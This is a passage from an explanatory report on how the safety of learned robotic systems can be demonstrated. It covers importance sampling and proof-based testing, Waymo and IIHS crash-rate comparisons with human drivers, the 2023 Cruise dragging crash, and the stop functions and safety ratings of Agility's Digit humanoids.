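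*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a later study of the same method, warns that naive attempts at caution can produce overconfident results. It also finds that safety claims should not be based on the trend in how often human drivers take over from a self-driving car. A supervisor might intervene less often because the machine has improved or because they have stopped paying attention.

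Bayesian methods may be more useful for deciding how fast to expand a fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company releases vehicles in stages and uses the safe operation of each stage to justify the next. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has run for 3 million hours without harm has a 99% chance of running another 30,000 without harm, so a small extension carries little risk. But the small risks accumulate, and the chance of reaching 6 million hours without harm is 50%, however many steps the company takes to get there.

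### Simulating the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling shortens a simulated test by including dangerous cases more often than they really occur and correcting for this afterwards. Each simulated failure counts in proportion to

real probability of the scenario ÷ probability used in the test.

Suppose that a child reaches across the arm's path in one task in 100,000, and that the arm then hits the child one time in 1,000. The true failure rate is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per task. With ordinary sampling, testers would have to simulate ten billion tasks to see about 100 hits. Instead, they include a reaching child in half of the simulated tasks, which is 50,000 times too often, so each hit counts as 1/50,000 of a failure. In 200,000 tasks they can expect 100 hits, and the estimate is

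100 ÷ 50,000 ÷ 200,000 = 10⁻⁸.

They get the same answer, with about the same precision, from a fifty-thousandth of the work.

Developers already test automated vehicles in this way. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained the simulated drivers around a test car to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most informative, which made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Feng is also the corresponding author of the proposal for provable probabilistic safety, which relies on such methods to make its statistics practical to gather.

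The speed depends on assumptions about the real world that the simulation can't check. If children actually reach across the arm once in 10,000 tasks, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and the 200,000 tasks would not reveal the error. Testers may also concentrate on the wrong danger. Suppose low sunlight blinds the camera in one task in a million and the arm hits someone in a tenth of those tasks, which adds 10⁻⁷ to the failure rate. A test designed around reaching children would probably include no cases of glare. Its result would be about 10⁻⁸, with a margin of error of some 20%, but the true rate would be eleven times that.

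He and colleagues rightly include such mistakes in their allowances for robot and surroundings error. But the allowances have to be smaller than θ, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that they are. To show by direct comparison that a simulated failure rate is within 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the real one, the maker would have to know the real rate about that precisely, which the simulation was supposed to make unnecessary. Engineers can measure ordinary differences between simulation and reality, such as in braking distance or image noise, and calculate their effect on safety, but only if they have thought of them. He and colleagues suggest several statistical techniques for estimating the two gaps and acknowledge that both are hard to measure.

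Formal proof could shorten the testing in a different way. Under the proposal, the maker first identifies a set of scenarios in which it can prove that no failure occurs, and samples only the rest. Suppose that it proves a plate-stacking arm harmless whenever nobody is within two metres, and that this covers 99.9% of tasks. If 3 million simulated tasks from the remaining 0.1% produce no failure, the bound on the overall rate is

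0.001 × 3 ÷ 3,000,000 = 10⁻⁹ per task,

which would otherwise take 3 billion tasks. By He and colleagues' own analysis, however, this reduces only the sampling error. The robot and surroundings errors stay the same size, because the mistakes that matter were always in the scenarios outside the proof.

### Updates and changing households

Every update to a learned policy produces a robot that nobody has tested. If a company updates the example fleet weekly, each version runs for about 385,000 hours in total. Even a week without failures supports an upper bound no lower than 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is more than 150 times the rate that matches HSE's ceiling for the public. He and colleagues agree that the maker must repeat the proof after each update. They hope importance sampling will make this quick enough, but they know of no effective solution in practice.

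The maker might argue that evidence from before a change still counts for something, citing recent Bayesian work described in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. That work applies the earlier evidence to the new version on the assumption that the change was an improvement. An engineer can sometimes show that a change improved conventional software by examining the changed lines, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that data from earlier versions are probably unusable for learned components.

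A record of safe updates provides only modest reassurance about the next one. If all n past updates were safe and the maker knows nothing else about its chances, the probability that the next update is safe is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. After ten safe updates, the eleventh still has a one in twelve chance of being unsafe. A maker can avoid the problem by updating rarely, or by relying on a separate barrier that the update does not change.

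The surroundings change too, partly because of the robot. A child may learn that the arm stops when someone waves at it and make a game of it, and parents who watched closely in the first month may leave the child alone with the robot by the sixth. Early buyers may also differ from later ones. If a child is nearby in 1% of tasks during the trial and in 10% after the robot becomes popular with families, injuries to children could become ten times as frequent even if the policy stays the same.

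He and colleagues have two replies. They expect most features of the environment to change slowly, so the maker can periodically update its model of the surroundings with new data. For people who react to the robot, they suggest assuming reasonable worst-case behaviour rather than typical behaviour. The second reply suits children better, because nobody has to predict what they will do. But it raises the robot's calculated risk, perhaps far above its real risk, and somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable.

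### A bruise, a death and an average

If the function f can only be 0 or 1, it gives a bruised shin and a fractured skull the same score. A threshold θ low enough for deaths then requires the maker to prevent bruises with the same rigour, while one high enough for bruises permits too many deaths. He and colleagues note that f can take other values, so a regulator could score a death as 1 and a bruise as 0.0001. These scores reflect severity, but they allow a maker to offset one extra death by preventing 10,000 bruises. Setting a separate threshold for each severity, as in aviation, avoids that trade.

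With separate thresholds, the most serious harms have the least data. Researchers can partly compensate by studying near misses. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values in a set of measurements, lets them estimate how often a value will be more extreme than any they have recorded. For cars, they record the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. If the shortest gaps follow the theory's curve, researchers can extend it to gaps below zero, which are crashes. However, He and colleagues caution that most practical cases may not meet the theory's assumptions. For a kitchen arm, near misses and injuries would also need to have the same causes. If an arm regularly passes within a centimetre of an adult's elbow, that may reveal little about how it behaves around a toddler it has failed to detect.

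An average over scenarios can also conceal who bears the risk. Suppose a robot causes fatal accidents at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per task and does 24,000 tasks a year in each household. The average household then has a yearly risk of about 1 in 42,000, well below HSE's public ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per person. But if all the accidents happen to toddlers, and only one household in a hundred has a toddler, each toddler has a yearly risk of about 1 in 420, nearly 24 times the ceiling.

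A regulator could require the residual risk to stay below θ for every group of people, not just on average. For each group, the maker would calculate the same average over only the scenarios that involve that group. This would require more evidence, because the rule of three would apply to each group separately. If toddlers live in 1% of homes, collecting enough hours with them takes a hundred times as long. The regulator also has to know which groups to ask about. Toddlers are an obvious choice, but the regulator may overlook people who use wheelchairs, or whose skin or clothing the camera detects poorly, until one of them is hurt.

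### Bounds from an explicit model of the world

*Towards guaranteed safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a related research programme that would begin with written assumptions about the world instead of samples from it. A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm.

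For a kitchen arm, the world model might allow for any person in view moving in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second, and the specification might forbid contact above a certain force. The verifier would prove that the arm always slows down in time. The proof would cover every movement up to that speed, so nobody would have to estimate how often children reach across the arm.

He et al. object that such models are either wrong or too cautious. A home is so complicated that explicit assumptions about it will contain errors, most likely about rare events. Broadening the assumptions to cover every rare event makes the bound on the risk too large to be useful. A robot arm that allows for a sudden dash by anyone in the room will stand still for much of the day. He et al. would instead train a generative model on recordings of real homes and draw scenarios from it, so that the arm could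 take account of what children usually do.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out a more general weakness in 1993, which is that a proof covers only a formal description of a product and its environment. Better proof techniques can't rule out that the description differs from the real product or environment. If the camera fails to detect the child, a proof about people in view does not protect that child.

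The same difference between model and world appears in the statistical approach as the surroundings error, where it may be harder to find. Anyone can read the assumption that people move at no more than 1.6 metres per second and disprove it by timing a running child. A generative model trained on recordings without toddlers contains an equally false assumption, that there are no toddlers, but it isn't written down for anyone to check.

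## Robotaxis measured against human drivers

Household robots have no accident record worth studying, but robotaxis do. Waymo operates almost 4,000 driverless cars among pedestrians and cyclists who never agreed to take part. The cars' software relies heavily on machine learning, so they provide the largest record so far of learned control near the public. They injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but they haven't yet driven far enough to show that they kill fewer. The record also covers the whole system, including the sensors and the staff who help remotely when a car requests it, so it doesn't establish how safe the learned policy would be alone.

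### Waymo's figures and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In a post of 24 September, Waymo reported that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The crash counts in the table are derived from Waymo's published figures. The intervals allow for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human rate as exact.

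| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The most important figure is based on only three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Luck is still a very poor explanation for so few, because a fleet that could expect 58 such crashes would almost never have as few as three. A more serious possibility is that the estimate of 58 is wrong, so it matters how Waymo calculates the human figure.

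Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. The comparison covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crowded city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs.

For crashes with any injury, Waymo also adjusts the human rate for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which a federal study put at 32% of the total. It divides the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, so that comparison probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

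The comparison also depends on whether the human rate counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company records only its own cars' crashes and miles, so its rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile among human drivers. In this example, using crashes per mile instead would make an equally safe robotaxi look twice as dangerous as a human driver.

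Waymo can't adjust for driving late at night, when crash rates are higher, because the mileage data are yearly averages. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records leave out untouched vehicles. If a robotaxi braked oddly and caused two other cars to collide, the figures would not include that crash. When Waymo can't get the police report on a possibly serious crash in time, it marks the severity as unknown, so the count of three could rise.

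The figures also combine every version of the software that Waymo has used without a driver. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that inferring safety from accident-free mileage assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo has repeatedly changed its software and the cities where it operates, but the results have stayed steady. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, close to the 82% it reports over 38 times that distance. This is some evidence that Waymo's way of releasing updates works, though it doesn't guarantee that the next update will be safe.

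### The insurance institute's comparison

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, such as a scrape that no ordinary driver would report. To account for this, the researchers removed trivial crashes from the robotaxi total instead of adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total.

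Researchers read companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and set aside about a quarter, mostly because the car wasn't driving itself, wasn't on a public road or hadn't really crashed. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these crashes.

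| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

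The 95% interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. The Austin result means very little because it comes from two crashes in about half a million miles. It is consistent with a true Waymo crash rate there anywhere from nearly 90% below the human rate to more than three times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark and no serious ones.

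The San Francisco result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, but Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city itself, and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busiest districts. Waymo's benchmark seems closer to the streets its cars actually use. Still, the direction of the San Francisco result is more reliable than any exact percentage.

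Injury comparisons also favor robotaxis because they sometimes drive empty, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can be hurt. Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty Waymo, and 25 of those damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes in which the car was occupied. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen about as much as those with injuries. This suggests that the cars really do have fewer severe crashes.

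Teoh and colleagues note that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit for the population, unless robotaxis add traffic. By Waymo's figures, a robotaxi could drive five miles for every human-driven mile it replaces and still cause fewer injury crashes. But a robotaxi ride that replaces a train trip replaces no human-driven miles, so it only adds to the danger on the road.

The two comparisons support each other, and Teoh and colleagues were probably cautious in counting every "maybe" against Waymo. But both comparisons take their crashes from Waymo's reports to the government and their driverless miles from Waymo itself, and neither covers any other company. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 41 crashes in driverless operation that met the researchers' test, but it published too little about its mileage to calculate a rate. No federal rule requires companies to disclose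 their miles, and Teoh and colleagues want one that does.

### Deaths

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the rule of three to the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. They found that a self-driving fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Waymo's 271 million miles almost match the distance, but people have died in crashes that involved its cars:

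- In January 2025, a speeding car ran into vehicles that had stopped at a junction in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died.
- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed the rider.
- In August 2026, a car hit a man in Dallas, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

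The Dallas death is not in the figures to June, and Dallas is not yet among the cities they cover.

These deaths belong in Waymo's total even though somebody else seems to have started each collision, because the human benchmark also includes drivers whom somebody else hit. If Waymo removed the crashes that others caused, it would have to remove them from the human total too, and police records rarely establish fault clearly enough for that. A careful driver can also avoid many crashes that someone else starts. When Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

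Waymo therefore counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, so a crash can be classified as serious even if the Waymo didn't hit the person who was hurt. The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light* describes a 2023 crash in San Francisco. The fleeing car hit a Waymo that had entered the junction on green, hit another car, and then struck pedestrians on the pavement. Waymo's report to the government lists the severity as serious, although its car hit none of the pedestrians. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports a similar case from July. Waymo said a car struck a woman pushing a cart and then swerved into a Waymo.

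Kalra and Paddock's death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's record, because it covers all American roads and counts deaths rather than vehicles. The IIHS data for the four urban areas allow a closer comparison. Human drivers there were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six by June 2026. It had two, if the crashes in San Francisco and Tempe were the only ones. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the record is encouraging but just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

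How much further Waymo must drive depends on how safe its cars are. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% improvement on the human death rate. Larger improvements can be detected in fewer miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the approximation behind such estimates is inaccurate when there are few crashes. An exact calculation for a fleet with a death rate 80% below the 2013 human rate gives about 580 million miles, roughly twice what Waymo has driven. The human rate may change before Waymo gets there, as it did in America between 1994 and 2013, when it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

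Kalra and Paddock thought this kind of evidence couldn't be gathered before release, because a test fleet of 100 cars would take 12.5 years to drive even 275 million miles. Waymo didn't disprove them, because it collected most of its evidence after it had begun to carry passengers, so everyone on those streets was in effect part of the test. Waymo says its crash statistics aren't meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough. It decides that before each release through a separate internal process, so the company itself has been choosing how much risk is tolerable.

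### How much better than a human?

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry held that authorities should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, which it called a "positive balance of risks". The commission added that if the balance is positive, some unavoidable remaining risk is no reason to keep the cars off the road.

The same year, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued in *The Enemy of Good* that waiting for much more than this would lead to more deaths. They modelled American road deaths over several decades if self-driving cars were allowed on the roads once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They also varied how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. Over the long run, the 10% threshold saved more lives than the others in every case they examined,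 and in some cases the difference was more than half a million lives.

The result depends partly on the assumption that cars improve through use. If a fatal crash caused by an immature car led governments to halt the technology for ten years, early release could increase deaths instead. A 10% improvement would also be hard to confirm. By the method in Kalra's earlier *Driving to Safety*, a fleet would have to drive about 51 billion miles, nearly 190 times Waymo's total, to show that its death rate is 10% below the human rate, and about 500 people would die along the way. A regulator who adopted the 10% rule would have to rely on simulations and minor crashes, because deaths could not confirm the improvement until the cars were already in wide use.

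The average driver is also a lenient standard. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States. A car that is 10% safer than the average driver could therefore be more dangerous than a sober one, and someone who never drinks could increase their risk by switching to it. Teoh and colleagues similarly argue that having fewer crashes than humans does not make a car "safe", since the human figure includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. They consider it equally legitimate to compare cars with average drivers or with good drivers, but only the comparison with average drivers is easy to make, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

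Parity with human drivers would allow about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour at 25 miles an hour, more than 500 times the airliner figure for a single failure condition. The same principle would require a much lower rate of fatal accidents from a robot arm that puts plates into kitchen cupboards, because people doing that task almost never kill a child.

Surveys suggest that most people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu, whose study is the source of the crash threshold that He and colleagues quote, asked 499 people in China whether they would accept particular levels of traffic risk. Each respondent judged either self-driving or human-driven cars, so nobody compared the two directly. For the same share of people to accept both, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe. For half the respondents to accept the risk, it had to be about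 a hundred times lower than it is now.

Waymo's 82% reduction in injuries of any kind makes its cars between five and six times as safe by that measure, which would meet the lower demand. For serious injuries, they are about 19 times as safe. But the survey asked about deaths, where the evidence is weakest, and no evidence yet supports a factor of a hundred. The survey may overstate how much safety people demand in practice, since Waymo now sells about half a million rides a week, although those sales reflect only the choices of passengers and not of the pedestrians who are also exposed to the risk.

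Part of the demand that robotaxis do more than merely beat the average driver may come from overconfidence. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants and found that people are reluctant to adopt cars that merely beat the average driver because they tend to think they drive better than average themselves. That is a weak reason for a regulator to set a stricter limit. A better reason is that passengers cannot slow the car down when they feel unsafe, and people outside it have no say.

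### When different people die

Robotaxis can reduce total deaths and still kill some people who would otherwise have lived. Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year and robotaxis cut this to 40. If 10 of the 40 would have died anyway, the robotaxis have saved 90 people and killed 30 others. Under a positive balance of risks, this counts as 60 lives saved, but the families of the 30 might not be comforted that strangers survived.

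The usual reply is that nobody could have known in advance who the 30 would be. If everyone's chance of dying on the road fell from, say, 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 25,000, each of the 30 had reason to welcome the robotaxis beforehand. This seems right, but only if everyone's risk does fall. If most of the 30 are children on scooters, whom the cars detect poorly, the children have been put in more danger to make everyone else safer. The German commission made a similar distinction. It allowed programming that reduces the total number of injuries, but prohibited offsetting victims against one another, and said that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

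Waymo's data give some reassurance on this point. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, so people outside the car have gained at least as much as anyone. The smallest reduction, 48%, was in crashes where one vehicle runs into the back of another. In the earlier IIHS data, the crash rate with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but that figure came from only three crashes, and the larger record now shows a rate below the human one. Waymo breaks down its results by type of crash but not by the victim's age or disability, so readers cannot tell whether small children have gained less than adults. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

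### One crash and a fault in every car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her before stopping. Its software then misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. A human driver would very probably have known that she was under the car.

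Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about them. The department said Cruise had first shown it video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this account. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. The federal road safety agency later fined Cruise $1.5 million for not fully reporting the crash. At the end of 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

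Cruise also recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software responded after a collision. Its recall notice estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a serious crash about once every 5 million miles. If Cruise's estimate was right, this fault alone was less dangerous than ordinary driving, and a regulator who looked only at failure rates might have let the cars keep driving while the company fixed the software.

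Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video" or an isolated incident. He is right about how to estimate a crash rate. But one event can show that every car in a fleet has the same fault, which may matter more than its effect on the average. It can also show whether a company tells regulators the truth. California depended on Cruise for most of what it knew about the company's cars, so losing trust in Cruise also undermined the rest of the evidence.

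Regulators were milder when Waymo found a fault in its whole fleet. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 robotaxis because their software could make them drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo had already sent out new software in November, so no cars had to go to a garage. But the Austin school district reported further violations after Waymo had told it about software changes, so the first repair had apparently not worked everywhere. Waymo knew of no injuries from the fault. Crash statistics don't include robotaxis that pass a school bus without hitting anyone, and the problem came to light mainly through cameras on Austin's buses.

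## Humanoid robots working without barriers

Unlike a robotaxi, which can brake and stand still when it detects a fault, a two-legged humanoid has to keep balancing even to stand. If a safety system cuts its power, it falls, possibly onto the person the system should protect. The American company Agility Robotics has therefore kept its humanoids behind barriers at customers' sites. It plans to deploy a new model, Digit 5, without barriers in 2027. But the company's operating record comes from robots that worked apart from people, and no published standard limits how often a humanoid may hurt someone.

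### Why cutting the power is dangerous

Digit 5 is nearly six feet tall and weighs 284 pounds, or 129 kilograms, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Launches Digit 5*. If its centre of mass is about 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases up to

129 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1,100 joules.

If the robot toppled like a rigid pole 1.8 metres long, its head would reach the floor at

√(3 × 9.8 × 1.8) ≈ 7.3 metres per second,

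more than eleven times the 0.63 metres per second that the contact limits allowed in the earlier example of a blow to the chest. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall would take about 1.3 seconds. An alert adult could step clear in that time, but someone kneeling to tie a shoelace probably couldn't. A real humanoid's knees would fold when its motors lost power, so it would come down more slowly and closer to its own feet.

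Engineers distinguish three ways of stopping a machine:

- A category 0 stop cuts the power at once.
- A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest under control, and then cuts it.
- A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop suits an arm bolted to the floor, because brakes hold its joints. A humanoid needs a category 1 stop, in which it can sit, kneel or lower itself to the floor before the power goes off, or a category 2 stop, in which it stands still but keeps balancing. Sitting is safer than standing if something else then fails, because halving the height of the centre of mass halves the energy of a fall.

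But sitting down takes time. In the earlier example of speed and separation monitoring, a robot that braked in 0.5 seconds had to start stopping when a person was 1.90 metres away. Suppose that a humanoid needs two seconds to sit and has to finish before the person arrives. With the other values unchanged, the distance becomes

1.6 × 2.2 + 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.33 = 4.30 metres.

A warehouse may have that much room. In most kitchens the robot would have to sit down whenever anybody came in.

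A controlled stop also needs working legs and balance. If a knee motor breaks in mid-step, the robot may have no safe way to stop. Balancing may also depend on a learned policy. NVIDIA, which supplies Agility with computing hardware and simulation software, says engineers train Digit's whole-body controllers in simulation and then use them in real warehouses. If such a controller also lowers the robot during a protective stop, the stop is no longer independent of the policy and gives much less reassurance than a separate stop does in a factory. A maker could write a simple sitting routine by hand, but it would have to take over from whatever posture the policy had left the robot in, perhaps in mid-stumble while carrying a full bin.

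Changing the body avoids some of these problems. A robot on a wide, heavy wheeled base stays upright without power. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a report by Bloomberg, describes legged humanoids as less predictable than similar machines on wheels and a bigger safety risk near people. A lighter body also helps. A 30-kilogram humanoid as tall as Digit 5 would fall with less than a quarter of the energy, though it would lift less.

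### How Digit came to have its own safety controller

*Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics' account of its safety work, explains that the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication with the controller failed, the lost signal triggered a stop and the heavy robot fell over, which created risks the engineers had not accounted for. Stopping when a signal is lost is good practice on a conventional machine because the machine ends up still.

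The company next moved a safety controller into the robot to intervene if the main software had a bug or made a bad decision. It added a category 1 stop, which also works when the robot loses communication, and a handheld pendant that lets the customer's staff intervene. Agility judged that these measures were "still not enough to guarantee the safety of people" nearby, and put every robot it deployed behind physical barriers.

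The barriers limited sales. Amazon tried two Digits in a warehouse south of Seattle in 2023. According to TMTPost's *Agility上市，人形机器人开始计算“转化率”*, a Chinese business article from November 2026, the robots could do the work, but only away from employees. Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst recalled that when the companies discussed a larger deployment, Amazon said that certifying the safety of its own wheeled robots had taken three or four years, and asked how a robot that has to balance would ever pass. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure.

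Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026. It uses new sensors and AI to detect people, and stops or sits if necessary to avoid a collision. Lights and sounds warn people when it is about to move. Koetsier also mentions evasive manoeuvres and an independent safety controller. In October, Agility added equipment from FORT Robotics. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot at once, and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. A wall camera could detect someone hidden from the robot behind a shelf, and a fault in the robot's head cameras would not affect it. But an external system depends on a communication link, so it is safe only if the robot can sit down without help when the link breaks.

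The company calls its aim "cooperative safety", which means sharing a space with people at a safe distance without barriers. It does not mean that the robot can safely touch them. Diez said that robots need the same ability in homes, and that they will reach homes by way of industry. Moving into homes will be harder than this suggests, because a warehouse worker can learn to stay four metres from a robot, but a family would expect a household humanoid to hand over a cup or help someone out of a chair. Agility Robotics acknowledges that robots in shops and homes will need far more advanced technology and more evidence of safety.

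No customer seems to have received a Digit 5 yet. Ticong (2026), in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, reported in August that the first units would reach customers in December 2026, but by the launch a month later, the date for early access was mid-2027. TMTPost reports early customer access in the first half of 2027 and general sale at the end of that year. EconoTimes' *Agility Robotics Starts Nasdaq Trading After $465 Million Raise* (2026) also puts the first customer access in 2027.

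### Which functions have a rating

A buyer who hears that a humanoid "meets PL d" needs to know which function the rating covers. The clearest published rating is for the earlier Digit. Agility announced that robot's new safety features in a March 2025 Business Wire release, and Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists them. The table shows them alongside the functions that matter most for working without a barrier.

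| Function | Robot | Published rating |
|---|---|---|
| Functions of the onboard safety controller | Earlier Digit | PL d, according to heise online and Automation World |
| Category 1 stop | Earlier Digit | Automation World lists it as a feature without a separate level |
| Detection of people | Digit 5 | Awaiting final certification in June 2026, according to NVIDIA |
| Independent safety controller | Digit 5 | Koetsier gives no level |

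The rating that heise online reported does not cover how reliably Digit sits down without falling, or how often it notices a person.

Detecting people matters most once the barrier is gone, but Digit's detection system had not yet been certified in June 2026. That month, NVIDIA announced that the system would run on NVIDIA hardware, and that NVIDIA and Digit's maker would check the software and AI components in NVIDIA's inspection laboratory "before final third-party certification". They would check them against ISO 13849, IEC 61508 (the general standard for the reliability of electronic safety systems) and the guidance on AI in ISO/IEC TR 5469.

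Agility Robotics also advertises "certified fleets", and a 2025 page by the company refers to an audit that included on-site checks for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards. Such checks are useful, but the robots worked behind barriers at the time, so the audit can't have established that Digit 5 is safe without barriers.

Agility is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new specification for AI in safety functions. The company wants makers to measure how well their models perform, identify the causes of failures and manage the remaining risk. It also wants them to monitor robots in use for unanticipated conditions and for "model drift", a gradual loss of accuracy. This is more demanding than checking the detector's hardware, but it is necessary because a detector can miss people even when no part is broken. If a detector overlooked one in 10,000 people who came near, and each of 1,000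 robots met 200 people a day, the fleet would overlook 20 people a day. Most of them would walk past unharmed, but only because of luck or another safeguard.

### What 65,000 hours can show

Agility reports that its robots have run for more than 65,000 hours. Claims Journal and TMTPost both give the figure, but neither reports whether anyone was hurt in that time. If there was no serious injury, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of

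3 ÷ 65,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ serious injuries per hour,

or one every 22,000 hours. With one serious injury, the bound would be about 7.3 × 10⁻⁵.

The first bound is 46 times the upper edge of PL d, which is 10⁻⁶ per hour. The bound is high because it is based on few hours of operation. A robot that could never hurt anyone would get the same bound after the same number of hours, so the bound does not show that Digit falls short of PL d.

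The two numbers also measure different events. PL d concerns failures of a safety function, while the bound concerns injuries from any cause, including a fall in which every safety function worked as designed. The record also could not confirm the PL d rating, because a function that fails dangerously once in a million hours has a 94% chance of running for 65,000 hours without such a failure, and one that fails ten times as often still has a 52% chance.

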